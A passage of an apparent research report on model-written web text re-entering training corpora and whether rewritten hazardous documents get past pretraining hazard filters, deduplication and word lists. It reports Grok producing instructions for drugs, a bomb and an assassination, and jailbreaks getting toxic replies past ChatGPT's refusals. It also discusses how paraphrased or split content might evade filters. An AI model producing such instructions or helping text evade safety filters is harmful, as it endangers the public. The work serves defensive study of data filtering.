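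| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph, 100 words or more | Not corrected | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first sampled in January to July 2026 | 15 pages of prose per site | Not corrected | 20.9% |
| Graphite | New English articles, January to March 2026 | Articles of 100 words or more | Not corrected | 49.9% |

Counting sites can give a very different result from counting pages. He and Govindan found 18 machine-written sites that shared one advertising account and together carried more than 290,000 posts. Dolezal and colleagues sampled one page per site, which gives a site with 20 pages as much weight as one with 20,000. This probably raised their figure, because model-written text is most common on little-known sites.

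The studies also differ on whether to count text that a model only edited. As Axios notes in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), a person may use a model to outline, draft, rewrite or edit an article. Visokay and colleagues count edited pages, while He and Govindan try to exclude them. In tests on 328 sites whose text a model had only polished, He and Govindan's method wrongly counted at most three as generated. Graphite's figure would change little either way, because its detectors rarely reported a mixture of human and machine writing.

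This distinction matters for reabsorption because a model that writes a page from a short request may add facts to the web, while one that only corrects a page's grammar does not. The 24 percent includes both cases, and Visokay and colleagues don't estimate them separately.

### One detector and two figures for English

Pew's figure is 10 percent, while Visokay and colleagues report 32.8 percent for English-only pages, although both studies used Open Pangram on crawls a month apart. Much of the difference comes from which pages each study included. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with too little prose for the detector to flag. Pew's methodology mentions no minimum length, so its sample presumably contains many such pages. If 58 percent of English pages have enough text, the same share as in the whole archive, and none of the shorter pages count as model-written, then 32.8 percent of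 the longer pages is 19 percent of all English pages.

The two studies also gave the detector different text. Pew used the full body text of each page, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and discarded menus and footers. Two model-written paragraphs are easier to detect alone than among a long list of links. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would have flagged 13 to 19 percent of English pages if they had not extracted the main text or set a minimum length. They say this range brackets Pew's result, but Pew's result of 10 percent is below it.

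Pew also seems to have used a stricter setting. Open Pangram scores each text from 0 to 1, and Pew counted pages that scored 0.2 or more, a threshold chosen to match the results of a commercial version, Pangram 3.3. With that threshold, the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent of English-only pages in the other study. Part of this gap must come from Pew's near-empty pages, which the detector would rarely flag. A setting that wrongly flags fewer human-written pages usually also misses more model-written ones.

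Correcting for errors explains only a little of the difference. With a false positive rate of 1 percent and an assumed recall of 75 percent, Pew's result becomes (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.75 − 0.01) = 0.12, or 12 percent of all English pages. If all of these are among the 58 percent with enough text, they make up 21 percent of that group. Pew's English sample may also include pages that contain a second language, where model-written text is less common. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only and mixed pages combined is about 28 percent. The remaining gap between 21 and 28 percent could come from menus, a recall below 75 percent in Pew's setup, or an overestimate by Visokay and colleagues.

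A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a third of English pages with at least a paragraph of text contained model-written text in mid-2026. Pew's data make it unlikely that a growing number of false positives explains most of the recent rise, although the lowest estimates in the pilot would imply that it does. Pew ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram 3.3, which flagged almost nothing in the early crawls but showed a similar increase afterwards. The same company makes both detectors, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

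The figure for longer pages is more relevant to developers than Pew's 10 percent. Developers' cleaning rules remove very short pages from a crawl, so the pages that Visokay and colleagues analysed are closer to the ones developers choose from.

### New pages and old ones

Graphite found that the share of model-written articles rose to 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and to 48 percent within two, but has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. The share in the whole crawl rose faster in that period than before. Both can be true, because a crawl also contains pages from earlier years. Suppose that models wrote 10 percent of the pages in a crawl, and that over the next year new pages replace a quarter of them. If models wrote half of the new pages, the crawl's share becomes:

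0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%

The model-written share of the crawl has doubled, though the share among new pages stayed at 50 percent throughout. Another year with half of new pages model-written would raise the crawl's share by less, to 27.5 percent. If all new pages followed the same pattern as Graphite's articles, the crawl's share would therefore grow more slowly and eventually level off near 50 percent.

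Graphite sampled only articles, leaving out company home pages, product descriptions and anything without a publication date. The share of machine-written text on those pages may not have levelled off. Owners also replace the text of existing sites. In a study of 34,172 sites with pages dated both before and after ChatGPT's release, He and Govindan found that the later pages looked clearly more machine-written on 14 percent of sites. When they shuffled the dates, only about 1 percent of sites showed such a shift.

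So far, model-written text has grown more slowly than some forecasts predicted. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* cites a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, which estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026. The article also notes that some paywalled sites, whose text is presumably human-written, block Common Crawl. Counts based on Common Crawl may therefore overstate the model-written share of the whole web, but not the share in training data drawn from Common Crawl, which lacks the same pages.

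All these counts leave out much online writing. Crawlers can't reach pages behind a login or inside an app, and many large social media platforms block them. Common Crawl captures some comment threads, but Visokay and colleagues score each thread as a single document, so their estimate doesn't measure how many individual comments came from a model.

### Subject matter and training sets

None of these studies measured how much model-written text concerns weapons or other dangerous subjects. Detectors respond to style, so their counts don't separate pages about plumbing from pages about toxins. The closest evidence comes from He and Govindan, who found that about 80 percent of machine-written sites had a clear financial purpose, against 60 percent of other sites. Many of the machine-written sites belong to service businesses such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics. The 18 sites that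 share an advertising account cover subjects such as recipes and home life, and each is built around one narrow keyword, such as eggs. Most model-written text is probably about similarly harmless subjects.

A very small share of a crawl can still be a lot of pages. An average crawl in the sample of Visokay and colleagues has 1.59 billion eligible pages, and the model-written share, 24 percent, is about 380 million. If one in a million of those contained a particular hazardous fact, the crawl would hold about 380 copies, roughly as many as the small models described earlier needed to learn most of an invented fact. At one in a hundred million, it would hold about four. The overall share of model-written text is the same in both cases, so it can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

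The share in a crawl is also not the same as the share in a training set, because the cleaning steps described earlier could raise or lower it. Keeping only long English pages would raise it, as would keeping the latest version of each near-copy. Combining many years of crawls lowers it. The crawls behind Olmo 3 run to late 2024, when the share was about 11 percent, but many are from before 2022, when it was close to zero. A developer who used only crawls from 2026 would start with a much higher share.

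Quality filters then change the mixture again, and a count of raw pages can't show in which direction. Simpler cleaning rules evidently let a lot of model-written text through. Before scoring any site, He and Govindan discarded every page that failed the rules written for Dolma, an open training corpus, so all the pages they used to identify machine-written sites had already passed one developer's test for usable training text.

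## Where does model-written text about weapons appear on the public web?

The clearest examples are chatbot conversations that users shared through public links. In August 2025 journalists found instructions for making illegal drugs, malware and a bomb among hundreds of thousands of shared conversations with Grok. Models also help write many biology papers and repair flaws in public software, but most of that text has an ordinary scientific or defensive purpose. No study appears to have counted the model-written pages about weapons in a web crawl, so the evidence comes from separate counts for particular kinds of source.

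### Shared conversations

Most chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to a web page so the user can send someone the link. In *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, Nolan (2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 shared Grok conversations. xAI had automatically published the links on Grok's website, apparently without users' knowledge.

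Nolan's magazine, Fortune, reviewed some of the conversations. In one, Grok told a user how to make a Class A drug, and in another it gave detailed instructions for assassinating Elon Musk. Forbes broke the story, and Gizmodo quotes its longer list, which includes the malware and the bomb. These answers went beyond naming a dangerous subject, although a chatbot's detailed instructions can still be wrong.

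Most of this material is not hazardous knowledge, which concerns mass harm. The malware comes closest, and nothing on the list concerns biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. xAI's terms forbid using Grok to develop such weapons, but they also forbid "critically harming human life", and Grok still planned an assassination.

Counts of exposed ChatGPT conversations vary widely. Nolan reports that Google had indexed more than 4,500, while 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a much larger set that a researcher had copied. 404 Media found that this set included confidential contracts, relationship problems and many requests for LinkedIn posts. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) mentions a lawyer who asked how to obtain land from an indigenous community and a researcher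 who documented their own academic fraud. Conversations like these are sensitive, but they contain nothing a hazard filter should remove.

After OpenAI withdrew the feature that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, about 50,000 disappeared from Google's results, but some copies remained online. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in a public web archive. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* gives a higher total because it includes other chatbots. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the archive said OpenAI had not asked it to remove anything.

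The same problem arose a year later with Anthropic's chatbot. In *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, Nolan (2026) reported that a particular search phrase brought up a long list of shared conversations. Their subjects included erotica, programming, work notes and fake book reviews. The search soon stopped working, but many of the pages stayed online. Anthropic said it does not give search engines a directory of shared conversations, and that other services may archive whatever users make public.

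A page that Google lists may still be missing from the crawls that developers train on. Many pages contain almost no text until a browser runs their scripts. Google's crawler runs these scripts, but Common Crawl's does not, and He and Govindan note that it therefore captures little text from such pages. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected shared conversations from five chatbots with an automated browser, which they had click on some pages to reveal hidden parts. Common Crawl may have saved little of the text on similar pages.

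Conversely, a shared conversation can disappear from search results and remain available for training. OpenAI added tags to shared conversations to ask search engines not to list them, but the tags don't delete a page or block a crawler from copying it.

Even if Common Crawl had captured all 370,000 Grok conversations in full, they would make up only about one in 4,300 of the pages with enough text to analyse in an average crawl. A developer's cleaning rules would then remove some of them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that FineWeb's rules kept only 3 percent of the nonsense pages from Nepenthes, but they should keep a larger share of coherent conversations.

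### Conversations in research datasets

Researchers also publish conversations as datasets, which can preserve text after the original page is gone. Yan and colleagues released 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, including 102,740 with ChatGPT and 14,415 with Grok. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a version downloaded in August 2026 that contains 129,584 conversations. *@GrokSet* (2026) holds 182,707 public threads in which people talked to Grok on the social network X over about seven months of 2025. X is largely closed to crawlers, so the dataset makes those threads easier to obtain.

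For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free use of ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations published. The first release contained about one million conversations, and Yan and colleagues list 3.2 million for a later release.

Neither WildChat nor ShareChat reports how many of its conversations concern weapons. Both report toxicity rates, which mostly measure offensive or sexual content. In WildChat, at least one of two classifiers flagged 6.6 percent of the chatbot's replies. One of the classifiers labelled 88.5 percent of the users' toxic messages as sexual. In ShareChat, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2 percent of replies overall and 6.3 percent of Grok's.

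These rates are a poor guide to hazardous knowledge, which can be conveyed in polite language. Yan and colleagues also sorted users' messages by purpose, and 39.6 percent were requests for information, a category that could include questions about nerve agents as well as train times.

Some WildChat users gave ChatGPT jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot write text it would normally refuse to write. Zhao and colleagues found seven widely shared jailbreaks that appeared 9,845 times in total. Depending on the jailbreak, between 16 and 71 percent of attempts produced a reply that a classifier flagged as toxic. So refusals don't keep all forbidden text out of public datasets. But a toxicity flag doesn't indicate whether a reply contained working technical information, and the names of several jailbreaks suggest that their users wanted pornography.

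Safety testers deliberately ask models for dangerous information. If they publish the answers that contain it, the dataset may have a much higher share of hazardous text than ordinary conversations do. Researchers can avoid this by withholding the answers or restricting access. He and Govindan took a similar precaution with more than a thousand harmless websites they generated to test their method, keeping them off the public web so that they would not end up in later crawls or training sets.

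Large datasets are usually stored as compressed files, which a crawler looking for web pages is likely to skip. They enter a model more directly when a developer downloads them for training. Zhao and colleagues themselves trained a Llama model on WildChat to make it better at following instructions. If the developer of a filtered model did the same after pretraining without screening the conversations, the training could restore some of the knowledge that the hazard filter had removed.

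### Biology papers

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) analysed 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They estimate that a model wrote or edited some of the text in 89 percent of the papers from December 2025.

Their method relies on 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT appeared, including "delves" and even "these". For each word, they extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how many papers would contain it if nobody used a model. If p is the predicted share of papers with the word, q is the actual share, and r is the unknown share among papers written with a model's help, then the proportion of papers with such help, β, satisfies:

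q = (1 − β) × p + β × r

Solving for β gives:

β = (q − p) / (r − p)

Since r can't exceed 1, β must be at least (q − p) / (1 − p). In December 2025, 50 percent of abstracts contained "these", against a predicted 33 percent, so models had helped with at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 percent, of them. A single word gives a weak minimum because many model-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore looked for papers with at least one word from a large set. Nearly every model-assisted paper contains one of those words, so r is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true figure. In simulations where they knew the true figure, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

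The estimate depends on the old trend continuing. People who read a lot of model-written prose may start using its characteristic words themselves, which would make the figure too high. Earlier estimates were much lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found signs of a model's involvement in around 10 percent of papers published in 2024, while Holzwarth and colleagues put the figure at 52 percent for biomedical papers that year. They attribute much of the difference from earlier work to methods that counted only the excess use of marker words, which misses many papers.

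Biology papers can contain technical detail, but the 89 percent figure greatly overstates how much of it models contribute, because a paper counts even if a model edited only a few sentences. Model use was also lowest in the Methods sections, where scientists describe their procedures. In December 2025, 32 percent of 255-word passages from those sections showed signs of model use, compared with 68 percent of passages from the Discussion. Model use was more common in countries where English is not the main language, which suggests that many scientists use models to improve their English.

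When scientists use a model only to polish a paper on a dangerous virus, the facts come from them and would have appeared anyway. The paper then adds to reabsorption only if the new wording helps it past a hazard filter. Developers can easily obtain open-access papers in bulk, and the papers normally stay online, so developers can't count on their removal. But developers can screen a collection of papers separately from the rest of the web, knowing that the documents in it are papers.

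### Security notices and exploit code

In cybersecurity, unlike in biology, people routinely publish details of weaknesses. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, the maintainers usually fix it and publish a notice naming the affected versions, so that users know to update. In open-source software the fix is also public, and a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the changed lines.

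Models now make some of these repairs. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) examined security notices on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and looked for signs that an AI agent had worked on the repair. It identified 469 such notices:

| Year | Notices with signs of an AI agent | Share of all notices that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 36 | 1.0% |
| 2026, to September | 431 | 4.1% |

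Nearly all of the evidence comes from the messages that programmers attach to code changes, which sometimes credit an agent by name. The true number is probably higher, because programmers can use an agent without crediting it. In 21 cases, though, the only evidence was a file of settings or instructions for an agent, which doesn't prove that the agent made that repair. The monthly total of notices has also grown. It never exceeded 422 in 2025, but each month from March to July 2026 brought at least 1,366 notices, and the busiest brought 1,704.

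These figures count repairs rather than exploits, the programs attackers use to take advantage of a flaw. A repair contains technical information, but it is meant to fix the flaw, and it becomes less useful to attackers as users install it. A model that learns about the flaw from a web crawl many months later will mostly be able to use it against systems that haven't been updated.

A model may also add security facts to the web that no human had published. If an agent discovers a new flaw, the maintainers' notice may be the first public record of it. But a large human-written literature of textbooks, conference talks and tutorials already covers the general techniques for finding and exploiting flaws. A developer who wants to remove cyber knowledge would have to filter out that literature first, which would make the model much less useful to defenders.

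Filters can also be designed to treat security writing as harmless. Mendu and colleagues classify tutorials on ethical hacking, in which people attack systems with the owner's permission, as acceptable discussion. Their classifier is meant to remove pages that promote harm, such as guides to financial fraud. A filter that follows this rule would keep an ethical hacking tutorial whether a person or a model wrote it.

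Public text with enough detail to help someone build a weapon is much scarcer in biology than in cybersecurity. A few model-written pages could therefore make a larger difference in biology than thousands of new security notices would in cybersecurity, but there is less evidence that such pages exist.

### Explainers, shops and content farms

Most of the machine-written websites that He and Govindan found have little to do with weapons. They had a language model classify 10,070 of these sites by main purpose, along with 13,851 other sites for comparison. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

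| Main purpose of the site | Machine-written sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a service, such as plumbing | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Publishing articles | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Selling goods | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Earning commission on products it links to | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Selling online software | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Personal or organisational | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Other | 5.7% | 8.4% |

Businesses have little reason to publish weapons instructions, which would drive away customers and advertisers. Some do write about related subjects, as when a pool-supply shop warns customers not to mix certain chemicals or a restaurant supplier explains how bacteria spread. Such pages are harmless on their own, and the web has long had many similar pages written by people.

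The sites that publish articles are more varied. He and Govindan found sites about birds, gemstones, tyres and wellness, and one group of 32 near-identical sites included one about science. The owners of those 32 sites apparently built them to carry paid links that raise other sites' search rankings. The articles on such a site are mainly filler, so the owner may not care much what they cover and may not even read them. A model could add a technical detail to an article without anyone noticing, but the owner would have no particular reason to ask for anything dangerous.

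Machine-written explainers are easy to find. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, using titles from the instruction site wikiHow. In 43.8 percent of the searches, at least one of the first ten results led to a machine-written site. Bing ranked these sites almost as highly as others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. The searches covered only everyday tasks, so they are evidence that models write many practical instructions for the open web, but not that models write dangerous ones.

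A general encyclopedia is more likely to mention weapons because it aims to cover everything. Grokipedia, which Grok writes, may well have articles on historical chemical attacks or the physics of nuclear reactors. Such articles usually give history and basic science rather than working instructions, but they could still contain fragments or paraphrases that get past a hazard filter.

People who write extremist material may want to help readers cause harm, but a page can praise an attack without explaining how to carry one out. Mendu and colleagues count endorsement of terrorism as toxic even when the page describes no technique, and they don't separate model-written pages from human-written ones. The number of extremist pages would therefore be a poor estimate of the number of hazardous ones. Much of this material also circulates in private groups and messaging apps, which crawlers can't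 reach.

### Why a direct count is difficult

Mendu and colleagues labelled three million pages from Common Crawl and two datasets built from it, the closest thing to a census of harmful text. Between 2.1 and 4.1 percent of the pages in each source were toxic, and another 3.4 to 10.6 percent discussed a harmful subject in an acceptable way. None of their five categories is specific to weapons. Visokay and colleagues counted model-written pages but did not classify them by subject.

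Combining the two approaches would require a very large sample, because even one hazardous page per million model-written pages could matter. He and Govindan's classification used up to five pages from each machine-written site, or about 50,000 pages. At one hazardous page per million, a sample of that size would contain 0.05 hazardous pages on average, so a researcher who read every page would almost certainly find none.

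To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a million, a researcher would have to check about three million model-written pages without finding a single hazardous one:

(1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05

None of these studies has examined that many model-written pages. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages, many of which date from before ChatGPT. Even if a quarter of them were model-written, that would be fewer than 1.3 million.

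The calculation also assumes that the check never misses a hazardous page. In practice a classifier would do most of the screening, and one with a false positive rate of just 0.1 percent would flag about 3,000 harmless pages in a sample of three million. Experts would have to read the flagged pages to find the few that mattered, if there were any. They would also have to decide whether a model wrote each one, and synthetic-text detectors make mistakes too. A developer that already has a hazard filter could do part of such a study by running a detector on the pages the filter removes and having experts examine a sample. This would show how much of the hazardous text the filter catches is model-written, but it would not cover the pages the filter misses, which matter most for reabsorption.

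## Do rewritten hazardous documents get past the filter?

A rewritten document usually gets past duplicate removal, and it may get past a word list if the rewrite drops the technical terms. Trained classifiers seem harder to evade. In the few published tests, rewording alone made little difference, and some detectors did better on model-written text than on human text. But none of those tests used a hazardous document that a model had rewritten in plain language for a general reader, which matters most for reabsorption.

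The purpose of the rewriting matters too. A content site asks a model for a fresh article to attract visitors and has no reason to think about developers' filters, so any article that gets past them does so by accident. Developers have models rewrite web pages to get better training text, and someone who wanted hazardous text in a corpus could reword it to get past filters. Nearly all the measurements come from researchers and developers who gave a model careful instructions, so they are only a rough guide to what content sites produce.

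### What a rewrite changes

Some developers block websites by address. This doesn't stop a rewrite posted on a different site, but it wouldn't stop an exact copy there either. A rewrite can also get past a word list by avoiding the listed terms, as in the copper glaze example, and past duplicate removal by sharing too little wording with the original.

A trained classifier may give a lower score to text whose style differs from its training examples. However, many classifiers are small language models, which can recognise that "starve the kiln of oxygen" and "shut off the air" mean much the same. A rewrite that keeps the instructions also keeps most of what such a classifier has learned to detect, so new wording is unlikely to hide the meaning from the classifier while leaving it clear to readers.

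Plain prose could even make a passage easier to flag. A journal paper may report a dangerous result in one paragraph, surrounded by statistics and references, without mentioning how anyone could misuse it. An explainer on the same result would probably name the subject at the start, say why it matters and leave out most of the statistics and references.

### Duplicate removal

Programs that look for near-copies usually split each page into short overlapping runs of words and compare them:

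similarity = runs found on both pages / distinct runs on the two pages together

Suppose two pages have 900 runs each. If they share 800, they have 1,000 distinct runs between them and the similarity is 800 / 1,000, or 0.8, a typical threshold for a near-copy. If a rewrite keeps 300 of the original runs, the similarity is 300 / 1,500, or 0.2, and both pages stay in the corpus.

The best measurements come from research on test questions, which developers try to remove from training data because practising on a test inflates a model's score. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for passages that matched the content of a test question but not its wording. A language model judged the candidates, and the researchers checked its judgements by labelling 190 candidates by hand. They then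 applied developers' methods for removing test questions. The table gives the share of matching passages each method removed, for two collections of programming problems.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Match of 50 characters, as used for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Match of 13 words, as used for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Near-copy detection plus a 13-word match | 0.09% | 0.00% |
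| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures probably understate how often duplicate removal would catch a rewritten web page. Many of the matching passages were not rewrites, since two programmers can set the same exercise independently, and a light paraphrase would share more wording with its source. Still, developers know that duplicate removal can miss rewrites. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for matching runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that the search will miss paraphrased or translated test questions.

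Spiesberger and colleagues also found that reworded material can teach a model about as much as exact copies. They trained Olmo 3 on half the questions of a reasoning test, with worked answers. Its accuracy on the whole test rose by about 20 percentage points, whether the questions were exact copies or reworded. On the MBPP programming problems, exact copies added 17 points on the practised questions and 2 on the rest, while reworded ones added 9 and 7. In both cases the model was practising a type of problem, and learning isolated facts may work differently.

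Duplicate removal is not a safety measure, but it does limit how many chances a hazardous document has to get past the hazard filter. Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of hazardous pages, and websites publish 20 rewrites of one document. If the filter's mistakes on the rewrites are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64 percent

If the filter instead treats all 20 alike, because it responds to their shared meaning, the chance stays at 5 percent. Real filters probably fall in between. A classifier that depends less on wording should be closer to 5 percent, so it offers more protection against many rewrites even if its average recall is no higher.

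### Word lists

The word-list test by O'Brien and colleagues shows that changing a document's format is not enough to get it past a word list. Of the 9,782 proxy documents in the test, 7,338 were Llama's rewrites of papers as lectures, articles or exams. The list missed about 194 documents. Even if all of those were rewrites, it caught 97.4 percent of the rewrites. The researchers kept each paper and its rewrites together when they split their data, so none of these documents came from papers used to build the list.

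Llama had to keep technical terms in the lectures and articles, but its instructions for the exams did not require this. If a third of the rewrites were exams and every miss was an exam, the list still caught about 92 percent of the exams. But exams on technical papers naturally use the papers' vocabulary, and the test included no explanations for beginners.

Rewriting can make phrases associated with harm much rarer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to turn potentially harmful web pages into educational material, a process they call recontextualisation. They used twelve prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, and produced more than 100 billion tokens. They then searched the original and rewritten text for a list of phrases in 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, and found them much less common in the rewritten text.

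A filter that looked for those phrases would therefore flag fewer of the rewritten pages. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the prompts told the model to remove or soften harmful material, so many of the phrases disappeared along with the content they described. The concern for reabsorption is a rewrite that loses the phrases but keeps the dangerous facts, and counting phrases can't distinguish it from a rewrite that removed both.

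### Trained classifiers

The most direct test of paraphrasing comes from computer security. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a classifier for malicious "skills", the instruction files that people install to teach AI agents new tasks. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini reword every sentence in 200 malicious skills while leaving the code and commands unchanged. Recall changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four trained versions of the classifier they tested. This suggests that a classifier can still work when every sentence has been reworded. But a web page about biology may have nothing equivalent to the unchanged code, so a hazard classifier might not do as well.

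Researchers have also tested hate speech detectors on text that models wrote from scratch. *HateBench* (2025) reports that Perspective, a Google tool for scoring toxic comments, had an F1 of 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.621 on text from GPT-4. Most of this drop could come from a difference in how much of the text was hateful, rather than from GPT-4 hiding hateful content better. F1 depends on that share, which was 72 percent for GPT-3.5 and 30 percent for GPT-4. A detector with 87 percent recall and a 28 percent false positive rate on both sets would have an F1 of 0.88 on the first and 0.69 on the second.

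*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen et al., 2026) reports a replication with nine models in which detectors did much worse on human-written hate speech than on model-written hate speech. Developers usually train these detectors on human text, so recall evidently doesn't have to fall when a model wrote the text instead. The comparison is imperfect because the human examples came from a separate dataset and GPT-5-mini labelled most of the model-written ones. About 85 percent of the hateful model-written texts came from jailbreak prompts, which may have made them blunter than what people post.

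A change of genre can have a large effect on how much harmful text a classifier catches. Mendu and colleagues tested HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, on web pages covering all five of their categories of harm, and its recall was 29 percent. After they trained it further on labelled web pages, recall rose to 78 percent. Some of the improvement came from learning categories that were new to it, such as self-harm and misinformation, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of style. The result still suggests that developers can correct this kind of weakness if they have suitable examples. For reabsorption, those would include plain-language explainers written by current models.

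Unfamiliar text can also cause false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filter removed a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. They suspect the classifier misjudged the exercises because they had trained it only on English. An appendix to *Safety Pretraining* describes a similar mistake by Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had asked to score pages for safety. One page jokingly described the sun as a massive glowing ball that sends out radiation, before introducing a student's robotic sunglasses. Llama gave the page 4 out of 5 for danger, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. A model that can read for meaning may still react to alarming words, in which case it could flag a lively rewrite more readily than a dry original.

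A rewrite can also pass a filter because the filter's rules allow it. The filter by Mendu and colleagues keeps neutral discussion of harmful subjects, so if a model turned an angry page endorsing an attack into a calm account of the attack, the filter should keep it. A developer who relied on this kind of filter to remove hazardous knowledge could let hazardous rewrites through even when the filter classified them correctly.

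### How much of the content survives

A rewrite that gets past a filter only matters if it still contains the hazardous facts. Developers who rewrite web pages for training try to keep factual detail. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a 12-billion-parameter model to write about 1.9 trillion tokens of new text for a dataset based on 99 Common Crawl snapshots. They told the model to preserve facts and specifics such as numbers. The lengths below are calculated from the paper's token counts.

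| Instruction to the model | Source pages | Length compared with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | Low quality | 83% |
| Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | High quality | 83% |
| Extract the knowledge | High quality | 67% |
| List the key information | High quality | 45% |
| Condense into a clear passage | High quality | 35% |

Length is only a rough guide to content, since a page can lose its advertisements and repetition without losing any facts. But Su and colleagues noticed that longer inputs led to oversimplified output with less detail, so they split documents into segments, with a limit of 512 tokens for the Wikipedia-style rewrites. A content site that asks for a short version of a whole article doesn't split it first, so its rewrites probably lose more detail. Errors accumulate if other sites then rewrite the rewrite, as *LLM as a Broken Telephone*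 (2025) found with repeated rephrasing of news articles.

Rewriting can also add facts. *Recycling the Web* compared the meaning of 1,000 pages before and after rewriting by converting the texts into numbers and measuring how close they were. Wikipedia-style versions stayed close to their sources and added no information, while the paper's own method, ReWire, paraphrased the pages and also changed their content. In an example from *RePro* (2025), the source page listed five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War, and ReWire's version added the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. A model trained to be faithful kept to the original facts and removed only clutter such as advertisements.

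When a model rewrites a page, any facts it adds come from its own training. If that model's training data wasn't filtered for hazards, it could add a dangerous detail to a page that was harmless when the developer screened it. A developer who rewrites web text should therefore run the hazard filter on the output as well as the source. Common Crawl's website hosts the Nemotron-CC dataset, so other developers may train on the dataset's rewrites without having screened the source pages.

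Maini and colleagues wanted to keep the facts but change how the text presented them. They first prompted the model for a high-level overview, but the results often left out important details. They later told it to retain as much knowledge as possible and to make every sentence safe when read alone, which preserved more. One published example turns a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and child. The reader learns what lynching was and why it was wrong, but the opening gives neither the year nor the city. If rewriting dropped such specifics from technical pages too, it would remove much of what makes them hazardous.

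There is no clear evidence that models trained on these rewrites recovered missing facts. A model trained only on the safest pages answered 34.6 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 33.0 percent when the rewrites were added. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the score rose from 27.1 to 28.7 percent, still close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Neither test focuses on the subjects of the rewritten pages, so the rewrites may have taught facts that the tests didn't measure. Maini and colleagues excluded the most harmful pages from this process and turned them into examples of refusals.

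They mainly studied how models behave, giving them harmful requests after further training on school mathematics, which often weakens safeguards. The model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of the requests, and the one trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8 percent. Adding the rewrites reduced this to 33.6 percent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering failed here but worked in their own experiments because a model can pick up a general willingness to help from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts appear in only a few documents. A developer could therefore use rewritten pages to teach caution and still want to remove pages with hazardous technical detail altogether.

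### Rewriting by content sites

None of these experiments sampled articles that content sites had produced from hazardous sources. Unlike the experiments, such sites probably ask the model for something readable and original rather than complete, so exact quantities and conditions are likely to be left out. The model may also refuse, or answer with a general warning. But the sites don't tell it to keep the technical terms, so a word list would probably catch fewer of these articles.

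A site owner who rewrites hazardous material without trying to evade a filter doesn't find out whether the page entered a training corpus, and so can't adjust the next one. Someone trying to get text past the filter might be able to test different versions, so results from ordinary paraphrasing are weak evidence of how well the filter resists that person. But even without testing, if thousands of sites word the same material differently, the filter removes the versions it detects and leaves the ones it misses. The filter would seem to work well to a developer who checks only the removed pages.

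A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask several current models to turn the harmless proxy papers into ordinary beginner's articles, then have experts mark which facts each article kept. They could then measure the filter's recall on only the articles that kept those facts. Otherwise, an article that passed because it contained nothing hazardous would look like a failure of the filter.

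### Facts spread over several pages

A document's facts can also end up on separate pages. In that case, better recognition of paraphrases would not help, because each page could be ordinary science that a filter should keep.

This could happen unintentionally. A site might turn one long technical paper into a series of short posts, each answering a different question. Developers can do this too when they split documents for rewriting. Su and colleagues rejoined their Wikipedia-style segments afterwards, but a developer who skipped that step would be left with several short documents, and a later filter would score each one separately.

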